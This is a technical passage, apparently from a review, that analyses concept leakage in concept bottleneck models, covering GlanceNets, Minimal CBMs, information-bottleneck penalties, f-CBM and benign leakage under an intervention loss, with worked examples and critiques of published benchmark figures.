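Taken literally, the remaining difference means that the accepted images leak about 13% instead of 30%. This could be a real improvement, since the accepted images are the ones that most resemble 4s and 5s and the scores may behave better on them, but the evidence is weak. The test set has about 8,100 images without the 4s and 5s, and the random labels for 85% of them shift the leakage score by about one point from run to run. That is equivalent to about seven points of leakage on the accepted images, so their true leakage could be close to zero or nearly as high as without rejection. A leakage score of zero also doesn't exactly mean no leakage, because 51.5% of the remaining digits are odd, and a classifier that always answers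 "odd" would score about 3%, more than the GlanceNet did.

On dSprites, rejection is even more clearly the reason for the low leakage. A model that leaks 98% when it accepts every image can score below 2% only if it rejects at least 98% of the images or leaks much less on those it accepts. The full GlanceNet rejected almost all of them, mainly because its decoder had learned to draw centred sprites and reconstructed the others badly.

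The GlanceNet withheld the information, but it was still in the concept scores. In their appendix on dSprites, Marconato and colleagues plot the GlanceNet's scores for the two regions and find them well separated, which they say implies substantial leakage. Anyone who reads the scores of a rejected image, or trains another classifier on them, gets the information.

The leakage score doesn't measure whether a model rejects the right images, since a model that rejected every image, familiar or not, would score about 0%, better than the GlanceNet. The ordinary CBM also had no rejection step. If it had rejected the same 85% of the digits, its score by the formula would be about 4%, close to the GlanceNet's 2%.

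### Leakage on familiar inputs

Neither test measures leakage on inputs like the training data. The encoders learned their concepts with no other label to predict, so joint training could not write label information into the scores. A GlanceNet with a real task does train jointly, and its class-dependent prior lowers the penalty for encoding label information in the scores.

In the earlier cats and dogs example, every animal has fur and a tail. The model could place the cat prototype at a logit of 6 for fur and 3 for tail, and the dog prototype at 3 for fur and 6 for tail. These logits correspond to probabilities of 0.998 and 0.95, so the model predicts every concept correctly. Each animal's latents match its own class's prototype, so the penalty for straying from the prior is zero. A single prior for all classes would penalize the model for separating cats from dogs.

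Suppose also that the encoder's spread is 1 for each latent, the same as the prior's. Compared with logits of 6 for both concepts in both animals, the code adds about 0.07 nats of concept loss but reduces the label loss from 0.69 nats to about 0.05. Marconato and colleagues weighted the two losses equally on dSprites and gave the concept loss seven times the weight of the label loss on MPI3D. The code would lower the weighted sum of the two losses under either setting. At test time the label predictor uses the encoder's mean, without the noise, so it separates the two animals perfectly.

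The rejection step would let all of this through, because every cat and dog lies near its own class prototype and the decoder was trained on thousands of both.

This example shows that the training objective permits leakage, but trained GlanceNets may not leak, because the decoder might discourage the code or the model might find a different solution. Testing this would require an experiment, such as training a GlanceNet on CIFAR-100 with only the 20 superclasses as concepts. Accuracy above the 20% ceiling would indicate leakage. Rejecting unfamiliar inputs would not hide it, since nearly all the test images resemble the training images.

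### The reply from theory

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, extend their account to familiar inputs. They define leakage, $\Lambda$, for a label that depends only on factors the concept scores should not contain. It is the average log-likelihood of the best label predictor that can use the scores, minus that of the best predictor that ignores them. For an even mix of cats and dogs, $\Lambda$ is 0 if the scores don't help predict the animal and 0.69 nats if they always identify it.

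They prove that

$$I(Z; Y) \le \Lambda \le I(G_{\text{other}}; Y),$$

where $G_{\text{other}}$ stands for the factors outside the concepts. So leakage can't exceed what those factors reveal about the label, and it is zero if the scores contain no information about them. Aligned scores contain none, because each depends only on its own concept and on independent noise.

They apply this to cats and dogs. Some factor other than fur and tail distinguishes the two animals. If the fur and tail scores are aligned, that factor can't influence them, so the scores can't reveal which animal it is. On this view, Havasi and colleagues were wrong to blame soft scores for the leak, because soft scores don't leak when they are aligned with their concepts.

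The proof is sound for aligned scores, but it assumes alignment, which a trained model would have to achieve. Marconato and colleagues write that a GlanceNet's concept annotations encourage disentanglement and monotonicity on familiar data, which "in turn" prevents leakage, but encouraging these properties does not guarantee them. In their measurements, GlanceNets are better aligned than CBMs but not perfectly aligned, and linear DCI cannot measure the factor that the argument depends on, the one outside the named concepts. The two explanations of the cat and dog leak are also compatible, because alignment describes a score without leakage, and restricting scores to 0s and 1s limits how much information a misaligned score can carry.

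### Conceded limits and later comparisons

In the 2023 paper, Marconato and colleagues name two major drawbacks of GlanceNets. First, the model aligns its scores with the factors that generated the data, but interpretability requires alignment with the user's concepts, which can differ. A colour-blind user, for example, may not be able to distinguish wavelengths that affect the image. Second, GlanceNets need a "moderate but non-trivial" number of concept annotations, and how to obtain them from the user remains an open problem.

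They also concede that GlanceNets are insufficient when concepts influence each other, and say that new solutions will be necessary. For example, heating a piece of metal changes its colour, so nobody can vary its temperature while keeping every other factor fixed. The 2022 paper had already listed the assumption of disentangled factors as a limitation, but claimed that GlanceNets work in practice without it, citing the digit test, where an image is either a 4 or a 5 and never both. That result is poor evidence for the claim because much of it comes from rejecting inputs.

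Linear DCI underrates an aligned score if the score follows its factor along a curve instead of a straight line. One recommendation is to measure disentanglement and monotonicity separately, by changing one factor at a time and recording how the scores change. No existing measure suits concepts that cause one another. According to the published version of *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, exact measurement also becomes impractical as the list of concepts grows, because the number of concept combinations grows exponentially.

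These measures of alignment would still not replace a direct measurement of leakage on familiar inputs. CTL and ICL would provide one, as would the gap between classifiers trained on true and predicted concepts described in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*. In 2026, *Measuring What Matters* compared CTL and ICL across an ordinary CBM, a concept embedding model, a Probabilistic CBM and an energy-based CBM, but not GlanceNets.

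## Information-bottleneck penalties on the concept layer

Because a GlanceNet has a separate prototype for each class, its penalty on the latents doesn't stop the "fur" and "tail" scores from telling cats from dogs. An information-bottleneck penalty puts a price on the extra information itself. Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced the principle in *The information bottleneck method* (2000). A representation $Z$ of an input $X$ should keep what helps to predict a target $Y$ and discard the rest, so training minimises

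$$I(X;Z) - \beta\, I(Z;Y).$$

Each nat that the representation keeps about the input costs 1, and each nat about the target earns $\beta$.

Applying an information bottleneck to a CBM requires choosing a target. If the target of the "black wings" score is the trait itself, anything else the score reveals about the species should be removed, but if the target is the species, that information is worth keeping. Almudévar and colleagues use the concept as the target in their Minimal CBMs, while *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) uses an objective that also rewards information about the label.

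### Minimal CBMs

Almudévar and colleagues want to minimise $I(Z_j;X \mid C_j)$, the information that the representation $Z_j$ of concept $j$ contains about the image $X$ once the true concept $C_j$ is known. Their encoder computes a number $f_j(x)$ for each concept and adds Gaussian noise to produce $Z_j$. One head predicts the concept from $Z_j$, and the label predictor uses all the representations. A representation head predicts where $Z_j$ should lie given the true value of concept $j$.

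The derivation starts from the definition. The representation depends only on the image, so

$$I(Z_j;X \mid C_j) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(z_j \mid x)}{p(z_j \mid c_j)}\right].$$

The numerator is the encoder's own Gaussian. The denominator is the distribution of $Z_j$ over all images with the same concept value, and computing it would require the whole dataset at every step. The representation head replaces it with a simple distribution $q(z_j \mid c_j)$. This substitution raises the result by the average of $\mathrm{KL}(p(z_j \mid c_j)\,\|\,q(z_j \mid c_j))$, which is never negative, so

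$$I(Z_j;X \mid C_j) \le \mathbb{E}_{x,c_j}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z_j \mid x)\,\|\,q(z_j \mid c_j)\big)\Big].$$

Training adds this bound, summed over the concepts and multiplied by a weight $\gamma$, to the usual concept and label losses.

For a binary concept, the representation head centers a Gaussian with variance 1 at 3 when the concept is present and at −3 when it is absent. If the encoder's noise also has variance 1, the penalty for an image with the concept is $(f_j(x) - 3)^2/2$.

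Two photographs of animals with fur might be encoded at 3.4 and 2.6. The concept head predicts fur correctly for both, and an ordinary CBM has no loss term that pulls the two values together. The bottleneck penalty is $0.4^2/2 = 0.08$ nats for each. If the two encodings were equally common, a noisy sample of $Z_j$ would carry about 0.074 nats of information about which one it came from, so the bound is close to the true value here.

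The model can still encode uncertainty under this penalty. Suppose a photograph is so unclear that the probability of fur is 0.55. The encoding with the lowest expected penalty is $3(2 \times 0.55 - 1) = 0.3$, between the two targets. Even this encoding has an expected penalty of about 4.5 nats, so the total penalty never reaches zero on data with ambiguous images.

### When leaking the label stops paying

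The bound also gives a way to work out how large $\gamma$ has to be. Let $L_y$ be the average label loss, with the label predictor using the noisy representations. Then

$$H(Y \mid C) - L_y \;\le\; I(Y;Z \mid C) \;\le\; I(X;Z \mid C) \;\le\; \sum_j \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}_j\big].$$

The left-hand side is how far the model's label loss falls below the best possible label loss from the true concepts. It can't exceed the total penalty before weighting. If the label loss has a weight of 1 and $\gamma$ is at least 1, leaking label information therefore adds at least as much to the weighted penalty as it removes from the label loss. With a smaller $\gamma$, leakage can lower the total loss.

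In the cat and dog example, every animal has fur and a tail. Suppose the model encodes cats at 3.5 for fur and 2.5 for tail, and dogs at 2.5 for fur and 3.5 for tail. The penalty is $2 \times 0.5^2/2 = 0.25$ nats per animal, and the label loss falls by 0.20 nats, from 0.69 to 0.49. With $\gamma = 1$, this encoding raises the total loss. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the weighted penalty is only 0.025 nats, and the concept loss rises by about 0.01 nats if the concept head treats the representation as a logit, so the encoding lowers the total loss.

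A label predictor that uses noisy samples classifies 76% of these animals correctly. If it uses the encoder's mean at test time, it classifies all of them correctly, because the means of the two animals never overlap. The bound limits the information in the noisy samples but not in the means.

Almudévar and colleagues tested how much information the representations contain about nuisance factors (properties of the image outside the named concepts) and how accurate the models are with incomplete concept sets. On Shapes3D, a dataset of computer-generated objects in coloured rooms, a model with a low $\gamma$ had a leakage of 2.5% and a task accuracy of 100%. This is an excellent result if the named concepts determine the label. If they don't, 100% is higher than the concepts alone allow, so other label information must still be reaching the label predictor, which is possible at low $\gamma$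 by the arithmetic above.

When the concept set is incomplete, a high $\gamma$ limits accuracy to what the concepts alone support, and Minimal CBMs have no side channel to recover the lost accuracy. So $\gamma$ controls the tradeoff between accuracy and leakage, much as Debot and Marra's penalty does for a side channel. But in Minimal CBMs the leftover information is in the named concept scores, and users can't switch it off.

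### Interventions with a known target

An ordinary soft CBM needs a rule for turning a user's correction into a logit, such as using the 95th percentile of the training scores. A Minimal CBM doesn't, because its representation head assigns a location to each concept value. Confirming that an image shows fur sets $Z_{\text{fur}}$ to 3, and denying it sets $Z_{\text{fur}}$ to −3. During training, the penalty pulls $Z_{\text{fur}}$ toward 3 for images with fur, so the label predictor is trained on values close to the one a correction inserts.

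In the leaky example, a dog has 2.5 for fur and 3.5 for tail. If a user confirms the fur and the model inserts the 95th percentile, which would be about 3.5 or higher, the evidence for "dog" disappears or reverses. If the model inserts 3, the tail score is still higher and the label remains "dog". Once the user also confirms the tail, both scores are 3 and the model has to guess. Correcting concepts this way removes the leaked information without adding false information, but accuracy still falls.

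### Compressing the input while keeping the label

Galliamov and colleagues start from a longer objective. Let $Z$ be the features just before the concept layer and $\hat C$ the predicted concept scores. Training maximises

$$I(Z;\hat C) + I(\hat C;Y) - \beta\, I(X;\hat C).$$

The first two terms reward scores that carry a lot of information about the features and the label, and the third penalises all the information the scores keep about the image. The symbol $C$ stands for both the annotated concepts and the predicted scores. In the code, the first term becomes the usual concept loss, which compares predictions with annotations, while the third uses the predicted logits.

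They turn the objective into a loss in two ways, both compatible with existing CBMs. Each adds two small heads that output a mean and a standard deviation for every concept logit, so the logits become random samples.

**The bounded loss** ($\mathrm{IB}_B$) replaces the penalty with quantities that are easier to compute. The scores depend on the image only through $Z$, so $I(X;\hat C) \le I(Z;\hat C)$, and the objective is at least

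$$(1-\beta)\, I(Z;\hat C) + I(\hat C;Y).$$

Further steps of the same kind lead to the loss

$$\mathrm{CE}(y) + (1-\beta)\big[\mathrm{CE}(c) - H(c)\big],$$

where CE is the cross-entropy of the label or concept predictions and $H(c)$ is the entropy of the concepts. In this derivation the compression term has disappeared. For any $\beta$ below 1, the bound rewards the scores for carrying more information about the features, and $\beta$ only lowers the weight of the concept terms.

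Galliamov and colleagues compute the entropy as the sum of the logarithms of the logits' standard deviations, so minimising the loss favours noisier logits, which restores something like compression. But the entropy term doesn't fix the scale of the logits, so a network can make their means larger until the noise no longer matters. Minimal CBMs prevent this by fixing the targets at 3 and −3.

The entropy term also made training unstable. On CUB, a soft joint CBM with the plain bounded loss reached a label accuracy of 60.8%, compared with 70.8% for the unpenalised model. Stopping the entropy term from updating the image encoder raised accuracy to 72.6%, and the main experiments use this version.

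**The estimator loss** ($\mathrm{IB}_E$) keeps the penalty and treats the entropies of the label and the concepts as constants:

$$\mathrm{CE}(y) + \mathrm{CE}(c) + \beta\, I(X;\hat C)$$

The model estimates $I(X;\hat C)$ by comparing the probability of an image's logits under that image's own Gaussian with their average probability under the Gaussians of 64 randomly drawn training images. If the two probabilities are similar, the logits contain little information about which image produced them.

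### Whether the label's leakage survives

The penalty on $I(X;\hat C)$ covers more than leakage. Because the scores depend only on the image, it splits into

$$I(X;\hat C) = I(C;\hat C) + I(X;\hat C \mid C),$$

where $C$ stands for the true concepts. The first part is the information that the scores are supposed to carry. On CUB it can be as much as 5.3 nats, enough to identify one of 200 species. The second part is the excess that Minimal CBMs penalise. The table shows what one nat of each kind of information costs and what it can earn under the two losses, with the label loss weighted at 1.

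| Information in the scores | Minimal CBM | Estimator loss |
|---|---|---|
| The named concepts | free, lowers the concept loss | costs $\beta$, lowers the concept loss |
| The label, beyond the concepts | costs at least $\gamma$, saves up to 1 | costs $\beta$, saves up to 1 |
| Anything else, such as lighting | costs at least $\gamma$, saves nothing | costs $\beta$, saves nothing |

Both losses discourage a "black wings" score from recording a photograph's brightness, but they do not rule out label leakage. In the cat and dog example, a perfect code in the fur and tail scores adds 0.69 nats to $I(X;\hat C)$ and removes 0.69 nats from the label loss. With $\beta = 0.5$, the value Galliamov and colleagues used, the code lowers the total loss by about 0.35 nats, not counting any small increase in the concept loss. All six values of $\beta$ they tried lie between 0.10 and 0.90, where label leakage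 still lowers the total loss if the estimate of $I(X;\hat C)$ is accurate.

Raising the weight above 1 would remove that incentive under either loss, but only Minimal CBMs can do this without also penalizing information about the concepts themselves. The estimator loss would then discourage the model from recording, for example, whether a bird has black wings, unless the concept loss offset this penalty.

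None of this applies to independent training, where the label loss never reaches the concept scores. There the penalty can only compress.

Galliamov and colleagues define concept leakage as "spurious or task-irrelevant information" in the concept scores. The code that tells cats from dogs is neither spurious nor task-irrelevant, at least for predicting the label, so their objective is consistent with their definition. But Havasi and colleagues set out to stop exactly this kind of leakage.

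### Accuracy on three benchmarks

The experiments cover CUB, AwA2 with 45 concepts, and aPY, which has 15,339 images in 32 classes of objects and animals. Galliamov and colleagues count six families of CBM. One of them, IntCEM, is a concept embedding model trained with simulated interventions. The table gives label accuracy in percent without a penalty, then with the bounded loss and the estimator loss.

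| Model | CUB | AwA2 | aPY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, joint | 65.0 → 65.4 / 65.5 | 85.3 → 84.5 / 85.6 | – |
| Hard, independent | 64.4 → 68.9 / 69.1 | 83.6 → 82.3 / 83.4 | – |
| Soft, joint | 70.8 → 72.7 / 72.6 | 87.6 → 87.8 / 87.4 | 79.7 → 85.0 / 86.0 |
| Soft, independent | 63.9 → 64.3 / 64.6 | 85.2 → 84.7 / 85.3 | 79.2 → 84.5 / 84.8 |
| Probabilistic CBM | 71.8 → 74.1 / 73.4 | 88.0 → 88.3 / 88.3 | 86.3 → 87.3 / 86.8 |
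| IntCEM | 75.9 → 77.8 / 77.3 | 88.4 → 88.4 / 88.6 | 86.9 → 86.8 / 87.7 |
| Autoregressive CBM | 76.1 → 77.7 / 77.4 | 88.4 → 87.6 / 87.9 | 87.3 → 87.1 / 87.9 |
| Network without concepts | 91.9 | 89.3 | 86.6 |

Galliamov and colleagues say in their abstract that the penalised models "consistently outperform" the originals. This holds on CUB, where every comparison favours the penalty, usually by two points or less. But on AwA2, label accuracy fell in 7 of 14 comparisons. Concept accuracy changed little, staying around 95–96% on CUB and 97–98% on AwA2.

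Several details make the gains harder to interpret. The unpenalised figures come from earlier papers, although Galliamov and colleagues report that their own runs came within one standard deviation of them. Training length also matters more than the penalty. On CUB, training the soft joint CBM for 1,000 epochs instead of 100 raised its label accuracy from 70.8% to 79.5% without any penalty, and the penalised versions then reached 80.6% and 81.0%. Galliamov and colleagues also state in the appendix that the label predictors received non-binary concept predictions and that they trained only soft models, which seems inconsistent with the rows labelled "hard". If the penalised hard independent model passed on soft scores, this alone could explain its gain of more than four points.

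Galliamov and colleagues call the sweep over $\beta$ inconclusive. As $\beta$ rose ninefold, from 0.10 to 0.90, label accuracy on CUB stayed between 72.2% and 72.9%, with no trend. This suggests that the penalty barely constrains the model and that the gain comes from something else, perhaps the noise that the new heads add to the logits. A model with the same heads and $\beta = 0$ would test this, but the published comparisons don't include one.

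### Leakage scores that compare concepts with concepts

Galliamov and colleagues measure leakage with two metrics that Espinosa Zarlenga and others proposed in 2023. The Oracle Impurity Score (OIS) measures how far apart two sets of AUCs are. The first set comes from classifiers trained to predict each true concept from each single concept score, and the second from classifiers given the true concepts as inputs instead. The OIS is 0 if the two sets match, so that, for example, the "black wings" score predicts the tail exactly as well as real black wings do. The Niche Impurity Score (NIS) measures how well the concept scores predict a concept after the scores most closely tied to it are removed, where 50% is chance.

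On CUB, the penalty lowered OIS from 4.7% to 2.0% in the soft joint CBM with either loss, and from 8.7% to about 6.1% in IntCEM. The hard independent model's OIS barely changed, from 3.8% to 3.6% or 3.7%. NIS fell by a few points in most models, for example from 66.3% to 62.3% in the soft joint CBM.

Galliamov and colleagues then removed the half of the concepts that carried the most information about the label, which makes leakage most useful for predicting the label.

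| Model on CUB | OIS, all concepts (%) | OIS, half removed (%) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft joint CBM | 4.69 | 16.29 | 11.60 |
| With the bounded loss | 2.01 | 13.26 | 11.25 |
| IntCEM | 8.74 | 20.85 | 12.11 |
| With the bounded loss | 6.15 | 17.22 | 11.07 |
| Autoregressive CBM | 3.90 | 14.16 | 10.26 |
| With the bounded loss | 2.84 | 10.96 | 8.12 |

The penalised models leak less in every case. But removing concepts adds almost as much leakage to a penalised soft joint CBM as to an ordinary one, so the penalty hardly limits the leakage that an incomplete concept set causes. This fits the trade-off described above, where encoding label information still lowers the loss by more than the penalty raises it.

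Neither OIS nor NIS uses the label. On CUB, they will still partly detect a leak about the species, because the species determines every concept, so a "black wings" score that encodes the species also predicts the tail. They would not detect information that separates two species with the same remaining concepts. The tests with half of the concepts report only OIS and NIS, not label accuracy, so a reader can't check directly whether label leakage survives by seeing if the penalised models exceed the accuracy ceiling.

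The published AwA2 results for the unpenalised autoregressive and probabilistic models need caution because they repeat the CUB figures exactly, including the standard deviations. The two datasets have different images and concepts, so this must be a copying mistake.

### Interventions under the two losses

Galliamov and colleagues replaced randomly chosen groups of concepts with their true values and averaged label accuracy over every number of corrected groups. On CUB, this average rose from 54.4% for the soft joint CBM to 65.6% with the bounded loss and 64.6% with the estimator loss. On AwA2, it rose from 84.8% to 91.5% with the bounded loss and 92.2% with the estimator loss. This is the best evidence that the penalty removes harmful information, because a label predictor that depends on information encoded in the concept scores loses accuracy when corrections destroy that encoding.

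They describe the accuracy of the penalised models as rising steadily with each corrected group, but the CUB averages don't easily fit that description. The penalised models start at about 72.7% without corrections, so an average of 65.6% implies that accuracy fell below the starting point at many stages of correction, unless the models in this experiment started lower. The gap is larger for the ordinary soft joint CBM, which averages 54.4% against a start of 70.8%. The penalty seems to have reduced the damage from leakage without eliminating it.

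Galliamov and colleagues also replaced some concepts with random ones and expected interventions to help less. With 64 concepts replaced on CUB, the ordinary model averaged 32.1% and the penalised ones 30.5% and 29.3%. They count this greater sensitivity to bad concepts as an advantage because the penalised models can be used to tell which of two concept sets is better.

### Training directly on a leakage score

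Another approach skips the general principle and minimises the published leakage measure. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, built a CBM called f-CBM for inputs that combine an image and a text, such as news articles with photographs. It passes CLIP's encodings of both to a single concept layer and trains everything jointly. The loss has a third term based on concepts-task leakage (CTL). Let $\hat I$ stand for an estimate of mutual information, and let $\Delta_i$ be the estimated information that the predicted concept $i$ carries about the label, minus the estimate for the true concept. The term is

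$$\left(\frac{\Delta_i}{H(y)}\right)^2.$$

CTL is zero when $\Delta_i$ is negative. Moreau and colleagues square the ratio instead, so the penalty also applies when a predicted concept carries less information about the label than the true one. They intend this to make the scores preserve all the information in the true concepts.

However, the formula compares only the amounts of information, regardless of source. Suppose the true value of "championships" carries 0.4 nats about an article's category, but the model detects championships poorly and its score carries only 0.3. The loss then rewards any change that adds the missing 0.1 nats, even if the added information about the category has nothing to do with championships. The term can therefore encourage leakage for poorly detected concepts.

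The estimate $\hat I$ must be differentiable to be used in training. Moreau and colleagues approximate the distribution of the scores by placing a small Gaussian bump on each score in a sample of inputs and adding up the bumps. They do this once for all inputs and once for each class. An input's contribution to $\hat I$ is the logarithm of the ratio between the density of its score within its own class and its density overall. Both densities leave out the input's own bump. The weight of the leakage term rises from 0 to its full value during training so that the term doesn't disturb early concept learning.

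The model also replaces the linear label predictor with a Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN). For each pair of concept and class, the network learns a curve that converts the concept's score into evidence for the class, then adds up the evidence. This addresses a cause of leakage identified by Parisini and colleagues, a label predictor of the wrong form. If a disease is likely only at a medium temperature, a linear predictor can't express that, and joint training will distort the temperature score until it can. A curve can express the relationship while the score stays accurate, and people can still read each curve separately.

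Moreau and colleagues compared f-CBM with an independently trained CBM and with CT-CBM, which selects a small set of easily detected concepts and uses a residual during training, then removes it. The table shows label accuracy in percent and CTL for the smaller of two CLIP models. AG News and DBpedia contain only text. N24News pairs articles with images, and the task is to sort them into four categories. They used 15 species from CUB, with written descriptions generated from each bird's traits.

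| Dataset | No concepts | Independent CBM | CT-CBM | f-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 90.6 | 86.6, CTL 0.028 | 91.0, CTL 0.244 | 90.6, CTL 0.005 |
| DBpedia | 100.0 | 97.3, CTL 0.027 | 99.3, CTL 0.448 | 99.2, CTL 0.003 |
| N24News | 98.5 | 97.3, CTL 0.027 | 98.3, CTL 0.377 | 97.7, CTL 0.005 |
| CUB, 15 species | 91.3 | 66.2, CTL 0.032 | 70.2, CTL 0.029 | 79.3, CTL 0.026 |

On the text and news datasets, f-CBM almost matches the network without concepts and has by far the lowest CTL. Moreau and colleagues claim that f-CBM has the lowest leakage on every dataset with both CLIP models, but on CUB with the larger CLIP model, its CTL is 0.045 and the independent CBM's is 0.025. The independent CBM's results on DBpedia and N24News are identical in all four measures, which suggests that one of the rows is wrong.

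In the intervention test on N24News, f-CBM was the only model whose accuracy kept rising as users corrected more concepts. CT-CBM's accuracy fell, and the independent CBM's rose at first and then declined slightly.

They tested the leakage loss and the KAN separately on N24News. The leakage loss lowered CTL from 0.279 to 0.075, and the KAN lowered it from 0.208 to 0.145. Neither changed label accuracy by more than about 0.2 points. These figures look like averages over the two settings of the other component. If they are, and if the full f-CBM has the CTL of 0.005 reported in the main results, then without the leakage loss CTL was about 0.285 with the KAN and about 0.27 with the linear predictor. The KAN would then reduce leakage only in combination with the loss.

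### A small leak in each of 195 scores

A CTL of 0.005 means that the average concept score carries excess information equal to 0.5% of the label's entropy. N24News has 195 concepts, so the excess information in their scores adds up to as much as 97.5% of the label's entropy if there is no overlap between concepts.

For example, suppose two classes are equally common and 195 concept scores each vary with a standard deviation of 1. Each score is 0.1 above its average for the first class and 0.1 below it for the second. A single score identifies the class 54% of the time and has a CTL of about 0.007, but a label predictor that adds up all 195 scores is right 92% of the time. Interconcept leakage is also close to zero because any two scores are almost unrelated. There is no evidence that f-CBM does this, and its gains from interventions suggest that it doesn't. But training on a measure that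 examines one concept at a time creates an incentive to spread label information thinly over many concepts, which the same measure can't detect.

CTL also depends on its reference values, which Moreau and colleagues obtained without human annotation. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a language model, proposed the concepts, and the "true" value of each is a similarity score between the concept's name and the input, computed by a larger CLIP model for images and a separate model for texts. These scores are soft, so they can leak information too. A photograph of a stadium may score higher for "athletic performance" than a photograph of a kitchen even if neither shows an athlete. CTL measures only the leakage that f-CBM's scores add to this, so a model that copied the similarity scores exactly would have a CTL of zero but still contain all their leakage.

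### How far to trust the estimates

A deterministic network gives almost every photograph its own concept scores, so the scores identify the photograph. For CUB's 4,796 training images, $I(X;\hat C)$ is therefore about $\ln 4796 \approx 8.5$ nats, whether or not the scores leak anything useful. This quantity is informative only with added noise, and its value then depends on the amount of noise. Minimal CBMs and the models of Galliamov and colleagues therefore use random representations. A label predictor that uses the means of these representations at test time removes the noise and can exploit information that the penalty did not measure.

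Minimal CBMs minimise an upper bound on the information in the noisy representation, rather than an estimate of it, and compute this penalty exactly for each image and concept. If the penalty is small, the true information is also small, and a bad representation head can only make the penalty too strict. However, the bound holds on average over the training distribution, so it gives no guarantee for unfamiliar images, such as the digits on which earlier concept models leaked.

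The estimator loss of Galliamov and colleagues also tends to overestimate, because it replaces the true distribution of the scores with an average over 64 images. Overestimating is safe for a penalty, but the estimate is crude. With 200 bird species, a given photograph has no other of its species in a random batch of 64 about 73% of the time. The estimate therefore mostly reflects differences between species, which the concepts are supposed to record, and only occasionally the variation among birds with the same traits, where leakage on CUB would be. After training, $I(X;\hat C)$ was higher in the penalised soft joint CBMs than in the ordinary one, although the loss is meant to lower it. Galliamov and colleagues explain that the ordinary model compresses too much and discards useful features, while their models retain more because they keep what matters for the label. They may be right, but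 that means the fall in OIS in this model, one of the largest in the study, can't be credited to less information about the input.

The leakage estimate in f-CBM is the difference between two approximations, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound. It also misses patterns finer than the width of its Gaussian kernels, which is about 0.4 standard deviations for 128 inputs under the rule that Moreau and colleagues use. If a score encodes the class in alternating narrow bands, with cats in the first, third and fifth and dogs in between, the smoothed distributions of the two classes look the same and the estimated leakage is close to zero. A KAN with a fine enough grid could still learn a curve that rises and falls with the bands. Joint training is unlikely to produce such an extreme code, but it will produce milder versions whenever they lower the label loss.

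A separate check after training would catch most of these cases. Makonnen and colleagues' measure, $I(y;\hat c \mid c)$, would work because the model can't adapt to the classifiers that estimate it. Galliamov and colleagues report neither this measure nor CTL, and Moreau and colleagues evaluate f-CBM with CTL, which its loss was designed to reduce.

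## Allowing leakage and training for interventions

Penalties on the concept layer are meant to remove information beyond the named concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga thinks nobody will use the resulting models, because they lose accuracy when their concept sets are incomplete, and he cites user studies in which people preferred accuracy to interpretability. Even when a language model proposes the concepts, CBMs still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. He therefore wants CBMs to leak in a controlled way that keeps interventions working, which he calls benign leakage.

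### Two conditions for benign leakage

His definition splits the representation of each concept $i$ into a part $\bar C_i$ that an intervention overwrites and a residual $R_i$ that it leaves alone. In a Hybrid CBM, the named scores are the parts that interventions overwrite and the unnamed units are the residual. With $R$ for all the residuals together, leakage is benign if it meets two conditions:

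- **Sufficiency:** $I(Y;R \mid C) \approx I(Y;X \mid C)$. The residual supplies everything that the image reveals about the label and the true concepts don't.
- **Localisation:** $I(Y;\bar C_i \mid R_i, \hat C_{-i}) \approx I(Y;C_i \mid C_{-i})$, where $-i$ stands for all concepts except $i$. Whatever a concept contributes to predicting the label sits in the part that an intervention overwrites.

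On CIFAR-100 with the 20 superclasses as concepts, sufficiency requires the residual to supply the missing 2.32 bits about the label. A residual that encodes the class itself does so, but it makes the superclass redundant, even though the true superclass alone carries 4.32 bits about the label. This residual therefore fails localisation, and correcting the superclass would have little effect on the prediction.

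Localisation can also rule out residuals that people would find easy to understand. In the earlier tumour example, the cancer has spread in 80% of high-grade patients and 20% of low-grade ones. If the two grades are equally common and each combination of grade and spread needs a different treatment, the grade carries 1 bit about the treatment. A residual that records whether the cancer has spread satisfies sufficiency. But once we know whether the cancer has spread, the grade adds only 0.72 bits, so localisation is violated by 0.28 bits. The scrambled residual that independence losses allow, whose meaning depends on the grade, satisfies both conditions exactly.

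### The intervention loss

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds the intervention loss to training. This is the label loss after every concept has received its true value:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,c,y)}\Big[\mathcal{L}_y\big(f(g(x \mid C := c)),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Here $g(x \mid C := c)$ is the concept layer after the intervention and $f$ is the label predictor. In a model without a residual, the concept layer then contains only the true concepts, so this is the loss that independent training uses for the label predictor. With a residual, the label predictor learns from the true concepts and the leaked information together. If it is flexible enough to fit the data, the lowest value the loss can reach is

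$$H(Y \mid C, R) = H(Y \mid C) - I(Y;R \mid C).$$

The data fix $H(Y \mid C)$, so lowering the loss means raising $I(Y;R \mid C)$, as sufficiency requires. On CIFAR-100, a sufficient residual lowers the loss from $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$ nats to zero.

This derivation does not favour localisation, since a residual that encodes the class also brings the loss to zero. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that localisation will follow anyway, because neural networks tend to learn the simpler of several solutions. The true concepts are already available after an intervention, so encoding them again in the residual would add complexity without benefit.

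To support it, he chose 22 neurons in an ordinary network and trained the network with the intervention loss but no concept loss. The neurons still learned to predict their assigned concepts, with an average AUC of 80.8%, and interventions on them raised accuracy. This shows that the loss can attach a concept to a particular neuron. The training still used the concept annotations, though, because the loss inserts their true values.

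Espinosa Zarlenga thinks that some older models implicitly minimise the same loss. Concept embedding models (CEMs) train with random interventions, which replace each predicted concept with its true value with a probability of 0.25. However, if the draws are independent, the chance that all 22 concepts are replaced at once is about 6 in 100 trillion, so random interventions train the label predictor almost entirely on mixtures of true and predicted concepts. The intervention loss trains it only on fully corrected concepts.

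The method also depends on the leaked information surviving a correction. In a joint soft CBM, the same number encodes the concept and the leaked information, so correcting the concept erases the leaked information. On AwA2 with 9 of its 85 concepts, joint soft CBMs trained with the intervention loss started out more accurate than independent CBMs but lost accuracy as users corrected concepts.

### Birds described by 22 concepts

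The main test uses 7 of CUB's 28 concept groups, chosen at random, which leaves 22 concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga compared a Hybrid CBM with 500 free units to an independent CBM, his example of a model with minimal leakage.

| | Hybrid CBM with intervention loss | Independent CBM |
|---|---|---|
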